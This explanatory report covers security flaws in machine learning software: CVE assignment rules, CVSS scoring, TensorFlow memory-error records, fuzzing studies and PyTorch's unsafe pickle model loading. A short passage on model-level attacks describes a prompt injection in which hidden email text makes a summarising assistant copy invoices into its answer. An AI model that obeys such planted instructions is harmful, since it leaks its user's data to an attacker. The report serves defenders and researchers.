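# Vulnerabilities in the software beneath machine learning systems, and how CVE tracking applies to them

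## The software under a machine learning model and how its flaws are tracked

A machine learning model is a large set of numbers, its weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful output. The weights do nothing by themselves. Programs train them, store them, load them into memory, pass questions to the model and return its answers. These frameworks, file loaders, inference servers and gateways, along with the hundreds of smaller packages they depend on, make up the machine learning (ML) software stack. The stack contains the same kinds of mistakes as other software, and attackers exploit them in much the same ways.

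Suppliers and researchers track such mistakes through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which has assigned unique identifiers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities since 1999. The programme developed around code that people write and can correct, and most of the software beneath a model is of this kind. But the model's behaviour comes from training, and an attacker can turn that behaviour against the model's owner even when all the code works as intended.

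### One request and one model file

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on its own machines, and a customer types a question into a web page. A web framework, the library that handles pages, logins and forms, receives the question and passes it to the company's application code. An attacker who takes over this layer gets the user accounts and database, as with any hacked website, and also the stored conversations.

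The application often sends the question to a gateway such as LiteLLM instead of directly to a model. The gateway offers one interface to many models, tracks spending and forwards each request to the model the company has chosen for it. It needs an API key for every outside provider the company pays. An API key is a secret string that gives access to the provider's service and bills usage to the company's account. An attacker who breaks into the gateway can therefore steal all the keys and read every prompt that passes through it.

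If the model runs in-house, the request goes on to an inference server such as vLLM or Ollama, which loads the model and answers requests to it. The server splits the text into tokens (the word fragments language models operate on), groups the request with other users' requests to keep the graphics processors (GPUs) busy, and runs the model repeatedly to generate the reply. All users' prompts and replies pass through the server's memory in readable form, and the model's weights are held there too. An attacker who can run commands on this machine can read the prompts and copy the weights, which for a privately trained model may be the most expensive thing the company owns. The attacker can also use the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

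The server runs on top of an ML framework, PyTorch in vLLM's case, which turns the model's layers into operations on tables of numbers. GPU libraries, usually Nvidia's, carry out those operations on the chip. The framework runs inside the server's own process, so a flaw in it exposes whatever the server can access. The GPU driver has higher privileges because part of it runs in the core of the operating system. A flaw there can give an attacker control of the whole machine and, in a shared data centre, perhaps access to other customers' work.

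Attackers can also use model files, which doesn't require a server open to the internet. A developer downloads a folder from a public hub such as Hugging Face, containing a weights file of many gigabytes, a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, and a vocabulary for splitting up text. A loader opens the weights file, reads the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, reserves memory to match, copies the numbers in and moves them to the GPU. Whoever made the file chose those sizes and positions. If the loader doesn't check for a false length, it may write past the end of the memory it reserved. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can also run code when a program reads them. In either case, the attacker may gain the same access as the person who loaded the model, often a developer with cloud passwords on the same laptop.

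### Flaws in code and attacks through the model

Here, a software flaw means a mistake in code or its default settings that an attacker can use. The loader with the false length has such a flaw because its programmer forgot to compare two numbers. Adding the comparison fixes it.

A model-level attack works through the model's learned behaviour. For example, an attacker might send a message containing white text on a white background to someone whose assistant summarises incoming mail. The hidden text tells the assistant to copy the last three invoices into its answer, and the model does so. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a language model's input to make the model follow their instructions. Adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them), poisoned training data and the copying of a model through its answers are also model-level attacks.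 In the mail example, the code that fetched the message, the server and the framework all worked correctly, and there is no missing check to add. Model-level and software-level attacks do overlap in practice, and Microsoft has assigned a CVE ID to a prompt injection in its 365 Copilot assistant.

### From private report to CVE record

For example, a researcher might find that an inference server will run any command that arrives in a certain kind of network message, without requiring a login. This flaw allows remote code execution, which means an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

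The researcher would normally report the flaw to the maintainers privately and keep it confidential until they have a fix or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the CVE programme does not require it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026, allows participants to follow any disclosure policy that does not prevent them from complying with the rules.

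The researcher gets a CVE ID from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign IDs within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that assign IDs to flaws in their own products. Others are open-source foundations, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. The CNA whose scope fits best gets the first chance to assign an ID, and this is often the supplier. Small open-source projects commonly have no CNA of their own and go through GitHub, which hosts their code and is itself a CNA. If no CNA's scope covers the product, a CNA of last resort assigns the ID. One of these is MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE programme.

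That last resort is under some strain. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described AI tools finding flaws in abandoned projects and deep dependencies, where it may be unclear who should assign the CVE number. He added that suppliers are often too overloaded to confirm a finding in time. Both problems are likely in an ML stack because it includes many small packages.

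Most deadlines start only when a flaw becomes public. If a CNA then refuses to assign an ID, or stays silent for 72 hours, it loses the right to be first to assign one. A Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, must then decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. Private reports have no such deadline, and the CNA must only answer "in a timely manner".

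If the maintainers agree, the flaw gets an ID, in this example CVE-1900-0001 (the programme reserves the year 1900 for examples). The ID can stay private for weeks. Once the CNA makes it public, the CNA should publish the CVE record, which describes the flaw, within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw in prose, give its type or cause, and link to at least one public page about it. It should also list any fixed versions, but the CVE Program tells CNAs to assign IDs whether or not a fix exists.

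CNAs should record the type of flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of mistake. If the server in the example ran the command because it turned bytes from the network back into program objects without checking them, the entry is CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. Each flaw of this kind has its own CVE ID but shares the CWE number, so people can count how often programmers repeat the mistake. In the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025), speakers urged quicker and better matching of CVE IDs to CWE types for this purpose.

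The number of CVE IDs in a part of the ML stack depends partly on how its programmers reuse code. If ten products contain the same vulnerable library, they share one CVE ID, and a product that only updates the library does not get a new one. But when ten teams each write the same mistake into their own code, each instance should get its own ID.

### What counts as a vulnerability, and who decides

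The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of "conditions or behaviors" through which someone can violate a security policy, "explicit or implicit". Only a semicolon joins the two parts, leaving it unclear whether a case must satisfy both. The server in the example clearly satisfies both. Harder cases tend to depend on the word "implicit", since two people may reasonably disagree about a product's unwritten security policy.

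A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) makes the initial decision about whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If a supplier concludes that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should accept that, but there is no equivalent rule for a supplier's denial. Still, a supplier that is its own CNA makes the initial decision about its own products, and a researcher whose private report it rejects has to open a formal dispute. A record that is kept after a dispute may carry the "disputed" tag permanently. If a CNA has made an honest effort and still cannot tell whether a flaw is a vulnerability, it should assign a CVE number so that people can refer to the flaw while they debate it.

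The CVE rules discuss default settings at length, and these matter for ML software because much of it began as research code for trusted networks. CNAs should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, especially if it surprises users or allows direct exploitation. They may decide otherwise if the default is widely known and consistently documented, so a maintainer can respond to a report by citing the manual, and the CNA may accept that response.

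Under the CVE rules, general-purpose malware is never a vulnerability, but a legitimate product that an attacker has secretly altered may be one. A product that exists only as a hosted service can have CVE records, under a special tag. CNAs may not assign or refuse a CVE ID solely because the product involves artificial intelligence. The programme does not apply rule changes to existing IDs and records, so a decision from 2024 remains subject to the rules in force at the time.

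### The severity score

Most records also carry a number from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a severity score from 0 to 10 computed from a flaw's characteristics. Version 4.0 exists, but 3.1 remains common, and its arithmetic is public. The formula and constants below come from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*; FIRST is the association of incident response teams that owns the system. An analyst picks a value for each property of the flaw, and each value stands for a constant. For the inference server that runs anyone's commands they are these:

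| Property | Value | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |

One more property, scope, records whether the damage crosses into a part of the system under separate access control. Here it stays put, and the score follows in three lines:

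Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

The 0.44 is 1 minus the loss of 0.56. The formula multiplies the three remainders, so the first loss adds the most to the score and each further loss adds less. The final step always rounds the score up to the next tenth. A score of 9.0 or higher is "critical".

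The score is sensitive to small changes in the scenario. If the same full control required a victim to open a malicious model file on their own machine, the attack vector would be local (0.55) and user interaction would be required (0.62), so the score would be 7.8. If the attacker could instead escape from the server into a separately protected host, the scope would change and the score would be 10, the maximum.

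The multipliers 6.42 and 8.22 come from fitting a formula to expert judgement. According to FIRST, a working group looked at real vulnerabilities to sort combinations of properties into low, medium, high and critical, then fitted the formula to that ranking with help from the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination it considered "high" may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. A gap of 0.3 between the scores of two flaws therefore means very little.

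Another weakness for ML systems is that the base score treats different kinds of loss as equal. A flaw that only lets anyone on the network download a company's private weights scores 7.5, and so does a flaw that only lets an attacker keep the server offline. Operators can correct for this with the environmental metrics, a second set of inputs meant for the organisation that runs the software. A company that marks confidentiality as highly important gets 9.3 for the flaw that exposes its weights. But suppliers cannot know how important confidentiality is to each customer, and the published score is usually the base score alone.

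The base score leaves out exposure for the same reason. The 9.8 applies equally to a server open to the whole internet and to one in a locked-down laboratory network. The operator can again adjust the score, lowering it to 8.8 if only machines on the same local network segment can reach the server, though that drop is perhaps too small for the difference in exposure. Similarly, if an attack works only when an optional feature is switched on, the analyst must score the flaw as though the feature were on, however few people use it.

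The base score also doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. CVSS has temporal metrics for the state of exploit code and of the fix, but none of their multipliers exceeds 1, so they can't raise a score even when attacks are widespread. They can lower a 9.8 to 8.5 if the flaw has an official fix and no known exploit code. Version 3.1 was partly an attempt to stop people from reading the score as a measure of danger. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists as a main change the explicit warning that CVSS measures severity and must not be the only tool for assessing risk.

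Each flaw is also scored separately. Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys told the CVE Program's July forum that weaknesses can become more serious in combination, and that CVE data should better capture such chains. For example, a gateway bug that leaks one key and a server bug that needs that key may each get a modest score, even though an attacker could use them together.

### From database to patch

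A CVE record contains fairly little information by itself. For two decades, most defenders read CVE records through the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a CVSS score and a list of affected products. The list follows a standard form, the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as a naming scheme for hardware, operating systems and applications. A vulnerability scanner lists the programs and versions on a company's machines, compares them with the affected versions in its data, and raises an alert when they match.

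In April 2026 NIST stopped doing this for every record. All records still enter the database, but according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), analysts now prioritize flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 executive order. NIST labels the rest "Not Scheduled". The critical software list includes operating systems, browsers, identity management, network tools and backup software, but no ML frameworks, inference servers or model gateways. Flaws in these can still get priority if attackers have exploited them, if the federal government uses the software, or if the software is a necessary part of a listed product. Anyone may also email NIST to ask it to look at a particular flaw. Otherwise the records stay as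 the CNA wrote them.

The missing scores probably matter less than the missing product names. A federal audit, covered in Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), found that nearly 80% of submissions already came with a score, and that CISA was scoring flaws separately through the same contractor. Without NVD's scores, users lose a second opinion, which matters because the CNA that supplies the score is often the company whose product has the flaw. Product names are harder to replace. Tenable, which sells a scanner and so has a commercial interest, warned of trouble for scanning programmes that rely on NVD's CPE data. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that suppliers have the same difficulty, because inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in an open-source component with the products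 that contain it, and that weak data produces false alerts. In an ML stack assembled from hundreds of packages, a missing name can also mean that a flaw triggers no alert.

An organisation that receives an alert still has to rank it against all the others. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that new CVE records for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, compared with 48,171 in the whole of 2025. Even the higher forecasts from early in the year were near 70,000. Nobody patches at that rate, and Ray Carney of Tenable reminded the CVE Program's forum that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, not whether an organisation should fix it first. Two other sources help organisations decide the order of fixes.

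CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have used. CISA adds a flaw when the flaw has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and defenders have a clear action to take. Absence from the catalog is only weak evidence that a flaw is safe, because attacks may go unnoticed or unreported, and a flaw without a CVE ID can't be listed even if it is widely exploited.

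The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, gives a daily estimate of the probability that someone will exploit the flaw behind each published CVE ID within the next 30 days. A statistical model trained on records of past attacks produces the estimate from features such as the product, the flaw's age and the existence of public exploit code. A flaw can score 9.8 on CVSS and 0.02 (a 2% chance) on EPSS because CVSS describes how bad a successful attack could be, while EPSS estimates how likely an attempt is. The estimates depend on the quality of the attack records and may well be less accurate for young ML products that few monitoring systems watch. They also cover attacks anywhere in the world, so a company still needs to assess whether its own server faces the internet.

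The team then installs the patch. On an inference server this can mean updating other software too, since a new version may require a newer framework, which may in turn require newer GPU libraries, and the team has to test each of these with its models. Even so, there is a case for deliberating less before patching. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One argued at the forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. If the patch fixes only part of the flaw, another may be needed, and the CNA may treat the remainder as a new vulnerability with its own CVE ID.

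## TensorFlow: hundreds of recorded memory errors

TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, has more than 430 CVE records. Most describe the same kind of flaw, in which an operation receives a table of numbers with an invalid size or value and the program crashes or accesses memory outside the table. No known attack has used any of these flaws, so TensorFlow is a good case for examining how useful CVE records are.

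### How a malformed tensor gets through

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. A colour photo, for example, is a tensor with a height, a width and three colour channels. Developers usually write models in Python, but Python is too slow for the arithmetic, so TensorFlow passes the tensor to a kernel, a C++ routine that carries out one operation. Python checks that a list index is within bounds, but in C++ the programmer has to add that check. Without one, a kernel given an instruction to read the thousandth number in a table of ten will calculate where that number would be in memory and read whatever is there.

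Generated code called a binding converts Python arguments into C++ ones. Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022) explain in *IvySyn* that the documented Python functions may add checks before they call the binding, but that anyone can call the binding directly and skip them. The programmer who wrote the kernel may have relied on those checks. PyTorch has the same weakness. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Rise From The Ashes*, give the example of its EmbeddingBag operation, whose documentation allows only certain numbers of dimensions, although the C++ code didn't enforce the limit.

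TensorFlow 2 removed another layer of checks. In graph mode, a developer describes the whole model before running it, and TensorFlow uses shape functions to work out in advance whether the tensor shapes fit together. Version 2 made eager mode the default. Eager mode runs each operation immediately, which makes debugging easier but skips the shape functions and any checks inside them. According to one CVE description in the Vulners database, the faulty calls would have been impossible in graph mode.

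### A class number that is too large

CVE-2022-41880, from November 2022, is a memory error caused by a small mistake in BaseCandidateSamplerOp, a function for training models that choose among many answers, such as all the words in a vocabulary. Comparing the right word with every wrong one would be slow, so training uses a random sample of wrong words. The function receives the ID numbers of the right words (`true_classes`) and the size of the vocabulary (`range_max`).

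With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a class number of 50,000 is invalid and should produce an error. But the function never compared the two values, so it read from the heap, the memory where a running program keeps its data, at a position past the end of the table. Such a read can crash the program or return unrelated data. According to stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow*, a tally of published records, the developers patched the flaw in one commit for version 2.11 and copied the fix into three older release lines.

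The record has a severity score of 9.1. The CVSS formula gives that score to a flaw that anyone on the network can exploit without a login, causing a high loss of both confidentiality and availability. But this function is used in training, and its class numbers come from whoever prepared the training data. A visitor to a website running the finished model cannot supply them.

### Finding crashes in bulk

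Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs and recording which ones crash it. Random bytes work poorly on TensorFlow because it rejects most of them for having the wrong type before any kernel runs. Christou and colleagues built IvySyn, a fuzzing system that avoids this problem by starting from the C++ code, which declares the type of every argument.

IvySyn rewrites the framework's source code so that each kernel runs a fuzzing loop when called. It then runs the developers' own tests, which call the kernels in a realistic setting. Each time a test reaches a new kernel, IvySyn calls that kernel repeatedly with awkward values of the right type, such as tensors with a dimension of zero or up to 15 dimensions, enormous negative numbers, and empty lists. Christou and colleagues chose these values after studying about 240 earlier TensorFlow CVEs and a set of PyTorch bug reports. When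 a combination causes a crash, IvySyn looks up the binding that leads to the kernel and generates a short Python script that reproduces the crash.

One of these scripts calls EditDistance, an operation that counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The script fills a tensor of positions with a number near minus 125 billion, and the kernel tries to write to an invalid address. TensorFlow's list of security advisories credits Christou with reporting the operation's incomplete validation, which was fixed in version 2.9.0. An entry from the following year covers an integer overflow in EditDistance that someone else found.

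IvySyn tested 1,159 TensorFlow and PyTorch kernels, crashed 184 and produced working scripts for 135. On a subset of 308 TensorFlow kernels, it found 80 crashes, while Atheris, the fuzzer Google uses on TensorFlow, found 47. Even after Christou and colleagues gave Atheris their own type information, it found only 64 crashes and took about 85 hours, compared with 9 hours for IvySyn. IvySyn's findings led the framework developers to fix 61 vulnerabilities, 39 of which received CVE IDs.

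Many of the crashes were fairly harmless. Of the 39 CVE IDs, 22 were for aborts, in which one of TensorFlow's internal checks fails and deliberately stops the program. An abort can disrupt a server, but it doesn't corrupt memory. Among the 135 scripts, Christou and colleagues counted 27 that might let an attacker read or write memory at a useful address. Most of the others could only stop the program, often because the kernel followed a null pointer. IvySyn doesn't build attacks on real applications, so even those 27 are only candidates for exploitation.

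PyTorch had 19 of the 27 more dangerous errors. But stack.watch's *Pytorch* lists only one PyTorch CVE for 2022 and none for 2023, so almost all of the 39 IDs must have gone to TensorFlow. The number of IDs evidently depended more on each project's habits than on how dangerous its bugs were.

### A language model that reads the code

Static analysis examines source code without running it. Ordinary static analysis tools do badly on ML frameworks because each checks only one side of the boundary between Python and C++. Yang and colleagues tried two on PyTorch. Bandit, which checks Python, raised 172 alarms, of which one was a real bug. The Clang Static Analyzer, which checks C++, raised 218 alarms, all of them false.

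Yang and colleagues' system, PHOENIX, uses a language model (GPT-5.4) to follow a tensor from one language into the other. The model first summarises 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 CWE entries as patterns of mistakes. For each pattern, it names a function that might contain the same mistake, and a search fetches that function's code. The model then writes out, in a fixed format, what one layer guarantees about the tensor's shape, type or device and what the next layer assumes, and looks for mismatches. When Yang and colleagues removed the step that fetches the code, false alarms rose from 5 out of 36 to 26 out of 43.

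The other 31 alarms were real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers have confirmed 26 of them and merged 20 patches. Two fuzzers running on the same language model found 20 bugs between them, only one of which was among the 31.

One of the bugs shows why fuzzers miss so many. Part of PyTorch's code for sharing memory between GPUs calculates how many channels fit in a buffer. It should divide the buffer's size by four bytes and by the number of processes, but a missing pair of brackets made it multiply by the number of processes instead of dividing by it. With eight processes, the check would allow 64 times as many channels as it should. A fuzzer could catch this only on a machine set up for this kind of sharing. Another bug made a pooling operation read numbers from the wrong sample, which can corrupt training without causing a crash. Such failures are common elsewhere in the ML stack too. Liu, Zhang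 and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs in five inference engines and found that over 35% caused no crash.

Yang and colleagues report no CVE IDs for their 31 bugs. Some of these bugs, such as inefficient algorithms, have little to do with security. But the bracket error is at least as serious as many of the flaws that got an ID in 2022.

### The rise and fall of the count

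The two stack.watch tallies give these totals, with 2026 running to April for TensorFlow and to May for PyTorch:

| Year | TensorFlow CVE records | Average score | PyTorch CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 9.30 | not listed |
| 2020 | 35 | 6.59 | not listed |
| 2021 | 201 | 6.62 | not listed |
| 2022 | 164 | 7.17 | 1 |
| 2023 | 22 | 7.78 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 7.50 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 7.00 | 16 |
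| 2026 | 0 | none | 2 |

TensorFlow's own advisories follow the same pattern, with 200 in 2021, 170 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. The totals are approximate, partly because one ID can cover several bugs. CVE-2022-23594, for example, needed fixes in multiple commits, according to the advisory on Ecosyste.ms.

Fuzzing explains much of the rise. About 40 of the 170 advisories from 2022 credit the Brown University group behind IvySyn, and TensorFlow's developers found about as many themselves. Most of the rest came from security companies, especially the Chinese firm Qihoo 360, and from other universities. The move to eager mode had given all of them more bugs to find. The project was also willing to publish an advisory for nearly any crash, including the aborts.

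TensorFlow has not explained the fall. A stricter policy is probably the larger cause. Parts of the present policy were in place by May 2024, though the exact date of the change is unclear. The easiest bugs may also have run out, but two years of heavy fuzzing can hardly have removed almost all the bugs, and outsiders went on reporting crashes. The bug bounty site huntr's *tensorflow / tensorflow* page lists a crash in a pooling operation, reported in April 2024, as "informative", meaning that it did not count as a vulnerability.

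### Why both projects call a model a program

TensorFlow's security policy, *Using TensorFlow Securely*, tells users to treat a model as a program. A model is a graph of operations, and these are powerful enough that loading a stranger's graph amounts to running a stranger's code. The policy therefore recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can access.

Someone who writes a malicious model can already do whatever the TensorFlow process can do, so a memory error gives them nothing new. For this reason, the TensorFlow project accepts memory corruption as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through a "production-grade, benign" model. It asks reporters to demonstrate the exploit on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

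CVE-2022-41894, for example, would not count under the present policy despite its score of 8.1, because the attacker has to design the model and get someone to run it. The flaw was in a 3D operation in TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and small devices. The operation moved forward through memory by the number of input channels instead of the number of output channels, and an attacker could use the difference to write chosen values outside the buffer.

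The policy also lists the input formats that TensorFlow's developers consider safe to accept from untrusted sources, including PNG, GIF, WAV and CSV. JPEG is not on the list, so a service that sorts users' uploaded photos would have to run its JPEG decoder in a sandbox to comply.

The *Security Policy* in PyTorch 2.6.0 also calls models programs and recommends a sandbox. It then says that nothing covered in its section on secure use counts as a vulnerability, and that section covers untrusted inputs as well as untrusted models. Read literally, this would exclude even a crash caused by a visitor's picture in an ordinary model, which goes further than TensorFlow's rule. PyTorch still invites reports and promises to investigate legitimate ones, so it may not intend the literal reading.

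These policies don't bind everyone who assigns CVE numbers. CVE-2025-2953 describes a crash in a PyTorch pooling function. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the flaw's "real existence" as still in doubt and refers to PyTorch's policy. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 5.5, while GitHub's advisory for the same flaw, in OSV's *GHSA-3749-ghw9-m3mg* (2025), gives it 3.3. The only difference is that the first rates the loss of availability as high and the second rates it as low.

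### Who can reach the faulty operation

In a typical deployment, the company chooses the model, and the service resizes each uploaded picture before passing it to the model. A visitor controls the colour of the pixels but can't choose which operation runs or pass EditDistance a tensor of huge negative numbers. To do that, they would need to be able to run Python on the server, in which case they wouldn't need the bug.

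Visitors can trigger some flaws, though. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* includes CVE-2023-25661, which the reporters demonstrated by crashing an ordinary one-layer model with an input that had a dimension of zero. CVE-2020-26270 affects two common kinds of sequence model, LSTM and GRU, running on Nvidia GPUs. If users control the input to such a layer, they can stop the process with a sequence of length zero. Vulners lists that flaw with a score of 4.4, less than half the score of the training function that visitors cannot reach.

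CVE-2023-25667 needs only a long animated GIF. TensorFlow multiplied the number of frames by the height, width and colour channels and stored the result in a 32-bit integer, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. For full HD video the sum is

346 × 1080 × 1920 × 3 = 2,152,396,800

so a clip of 346 frames, under 12 seconds at 30 frames a second, is enough to overflow it and crash the program. GIF is one of the formats that TensorFlow calls safe, so a flaw like this has a much better claim to a CVE ID even under the present policy.

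RadicalNotion.AI's *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* counts 432 TensorFlow CVEs, and Watchstack's *tensorflow* page counts 439. Both report that none are in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, and Watchstack gives an average EPSS estimate of 0.39%. RadicalNotion.AI finds exploit code for 260 flaws and Watchstack for 2, perhaps because RadicalNotion.AI counts every script that crashes TensorFlow as an exploit. The lack of known attacks is least informative for simple crashes, since a company whose image service crashed and restarted might never look for an attacker.

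### Whether to number them all

The best argument for giving every flaw a CVE number is that framework developers can't see how other people's products use their operations. Christou and colleagues point to IBM, which said an attacker could exploit TensorFlow memory errors in its Watson Discovery service with a specially crafted request. A company that stays on an old release also needs a way to learn which fixes it lacks. Researchers have used the records too, basing IvySyn's choice of test values on earlier CVEs.

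TensorFlow produced 365 records in 2021 and 2022, an average of one every two days, and each could set off an alert at every company running an affected version. Someone then had to read the record, and would usually find that the attacker needed to be running code on the machine already. The severity scores did little to help sort the records. Arch Linux's *AVG 1962*, an assessment of a batch from 2021, rates many of the flaws low.

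Errors also arise as records pass between databases. According to CVE-2025-55556, TensorFlow gives random results when compiling a layer called Embedding, but stack.watch files the record under "Embedded Malicious Code", presumably because the words look alike. CVE-2025-46152 concerns a PyTorch bit-shifting operation that gives a wrong answer, but vuln.today presents it as a flaw that could let attackers write outside a buffer.

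The case against issuing CVEs seems stronger for flaws that only someone already running code can trigger. An ordinary bug report would get them fixed without sending an alert to thousands of companies. But TensorFlow's present rule probably excludes too much. A company may have a private model with an unusual layer that a visitor's input can crash, and the reporter might find no published Alphabet model on which to demonstrate the flaw. It would help if each record stated whether the attacker must control the input's values, its shape, the training data or the model itself. CVSS 3.1 has no field for this, which partly explains why a flaw in a training function scored 9.1 and a crash from an empty sequence scored 4.4.

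## PyTorch: model files that run code when loaded

TensorFlow and PyTorch both tell users to treat a model as a program, and many PyTorch files literally are programs. PyTorch saves models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out as it reads the file. An attacker who makes the file chooses those instructions, and so can take over the machine without exploiting a memory error.

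### A small program inside the file

Pickle can save almost any Python object. An object may contain other objects, and its class may have to set it up in a particular way, so pickle stores the steps for rebuilding it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that reads these steps as a stack machine. It carries out one instruction at a time and keeps unfinished work on a stack, adding and removing items at the top.

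A file that prints a greeting when someone loads it needs only five instructions:

| Instruction | What Python does |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL `builtins print` | Finds the function `print` and puts it on the stack |
| BINUNICODE `Hello` | Puts the text "Hello" on the stack |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a one-item list of arguments |
| REDUCE | Takes both items off, calls `print("Hello")` and puts the result back |
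| STOP | Ends and returns the item on top of the stack |

The greeting appears while the file is still loading. If the first line instead named a function that runs system commands, the file's author could do anything the user's account can do. PyTorch can't ban REDUCE, because ordinary model files use it to call the function that rebuilds each tensor.

Adding a harmful call to a model file doesn't have to damage the model. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) inserted harmful calls into ordinary models from Hugging Face and kept only the files that still loaded without errors. Someone who opened one would get a working model and probably notice nothing.

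### The loading mode that PyTorch recommended

PyTorch users open model files with `torch.load`. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns that unpickling untrusted data can run arbitrary code, but for years `torch.load` passed files to pickle without restrictions. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), PyTorch 1.13 introduced a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`. In this mode, PyTorch reads the file's instructions itself and accepts only functions on an allowlist, mainly those that rebuild tensors and simple values. The greeting file would produce an error because `print` isn't on the list.

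The restricted mode has drawbacks. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that in this mode the file supplies only the weights, so the user must get the model's code elsewhere, and that code may be no more trustworthy than the file. Many harmless models also fail to load. Pradhan and colleagues cite a test in which the mode rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face. Some suppliers, including Ultralytics, whose YOLO models detect objects in images, tell users to switch it off.

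PyTorch still made the restricted mode the default in version 2.6, after warning users from version 2.4. The announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, calls ordinary pickle loading "inherently unsafe" and cites an attack on large computing clusters by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. By then the official documentation described `weights_only=True` as safe and recommended it, according to the abstract of *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a 2025 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON.

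The security researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that this assurance was wrong. In the advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) reproduces, Zhou argues that people choose the restricted mode because they know the other one is unsafe, but that an attacker can run code in both. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the record for this flaw, gives it a critical score of 9.3 and lists PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed.

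PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6, which Weekly Project News dates to 29 January 2025, and promoted the release's new default as an "important security improvement". Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) shows that GitHub reserved the CVE ID on 8 April and published the record on 18 April, 11 weeks after the release. Until then, users of 2.5.1 who had followed the documentation and switched on the restricted mode had no CVE alert warning them that it didn't protect them.

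Accounts of the mechanism differ. *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, Conference Intel's summary of a talk at the Black Hat security conference, attributes the attack to TorchScript, a format that stores a model's operations along with its weights. PyTorch runs these files through a separate engine with over 2,000 built-in operations, including one that reads files and one that writes them. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) support this account in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. They found that the attack takes effect when the model runs, not while it loads, and that it let them write files. Writing files can be enough to take over a machine, since an attacker can add their own key to the list of keys accepted for login.

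But Alexander Lent, commenting on a Red Hat bug report by Hanwate (2025), traced the fix to tar archives, an old file type that PyTorch still loaded unsafely even in restricted mode. In both accounts, the allowlist worked, but `torch.load` sent some files to a loader that didn't use it.

Zhou also found a flaw in the restricted reader itself, CVE-2026-24747, whose advisory appeared in January 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the reader applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, which corrupted memory. It also did not check the declared number of elements against the amount of data the file contained. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. *CVE-2026-24747*, a page in the security tracker of the Linux distribution Debian, still lists the PyTorch packages in two releases as vulnerable.

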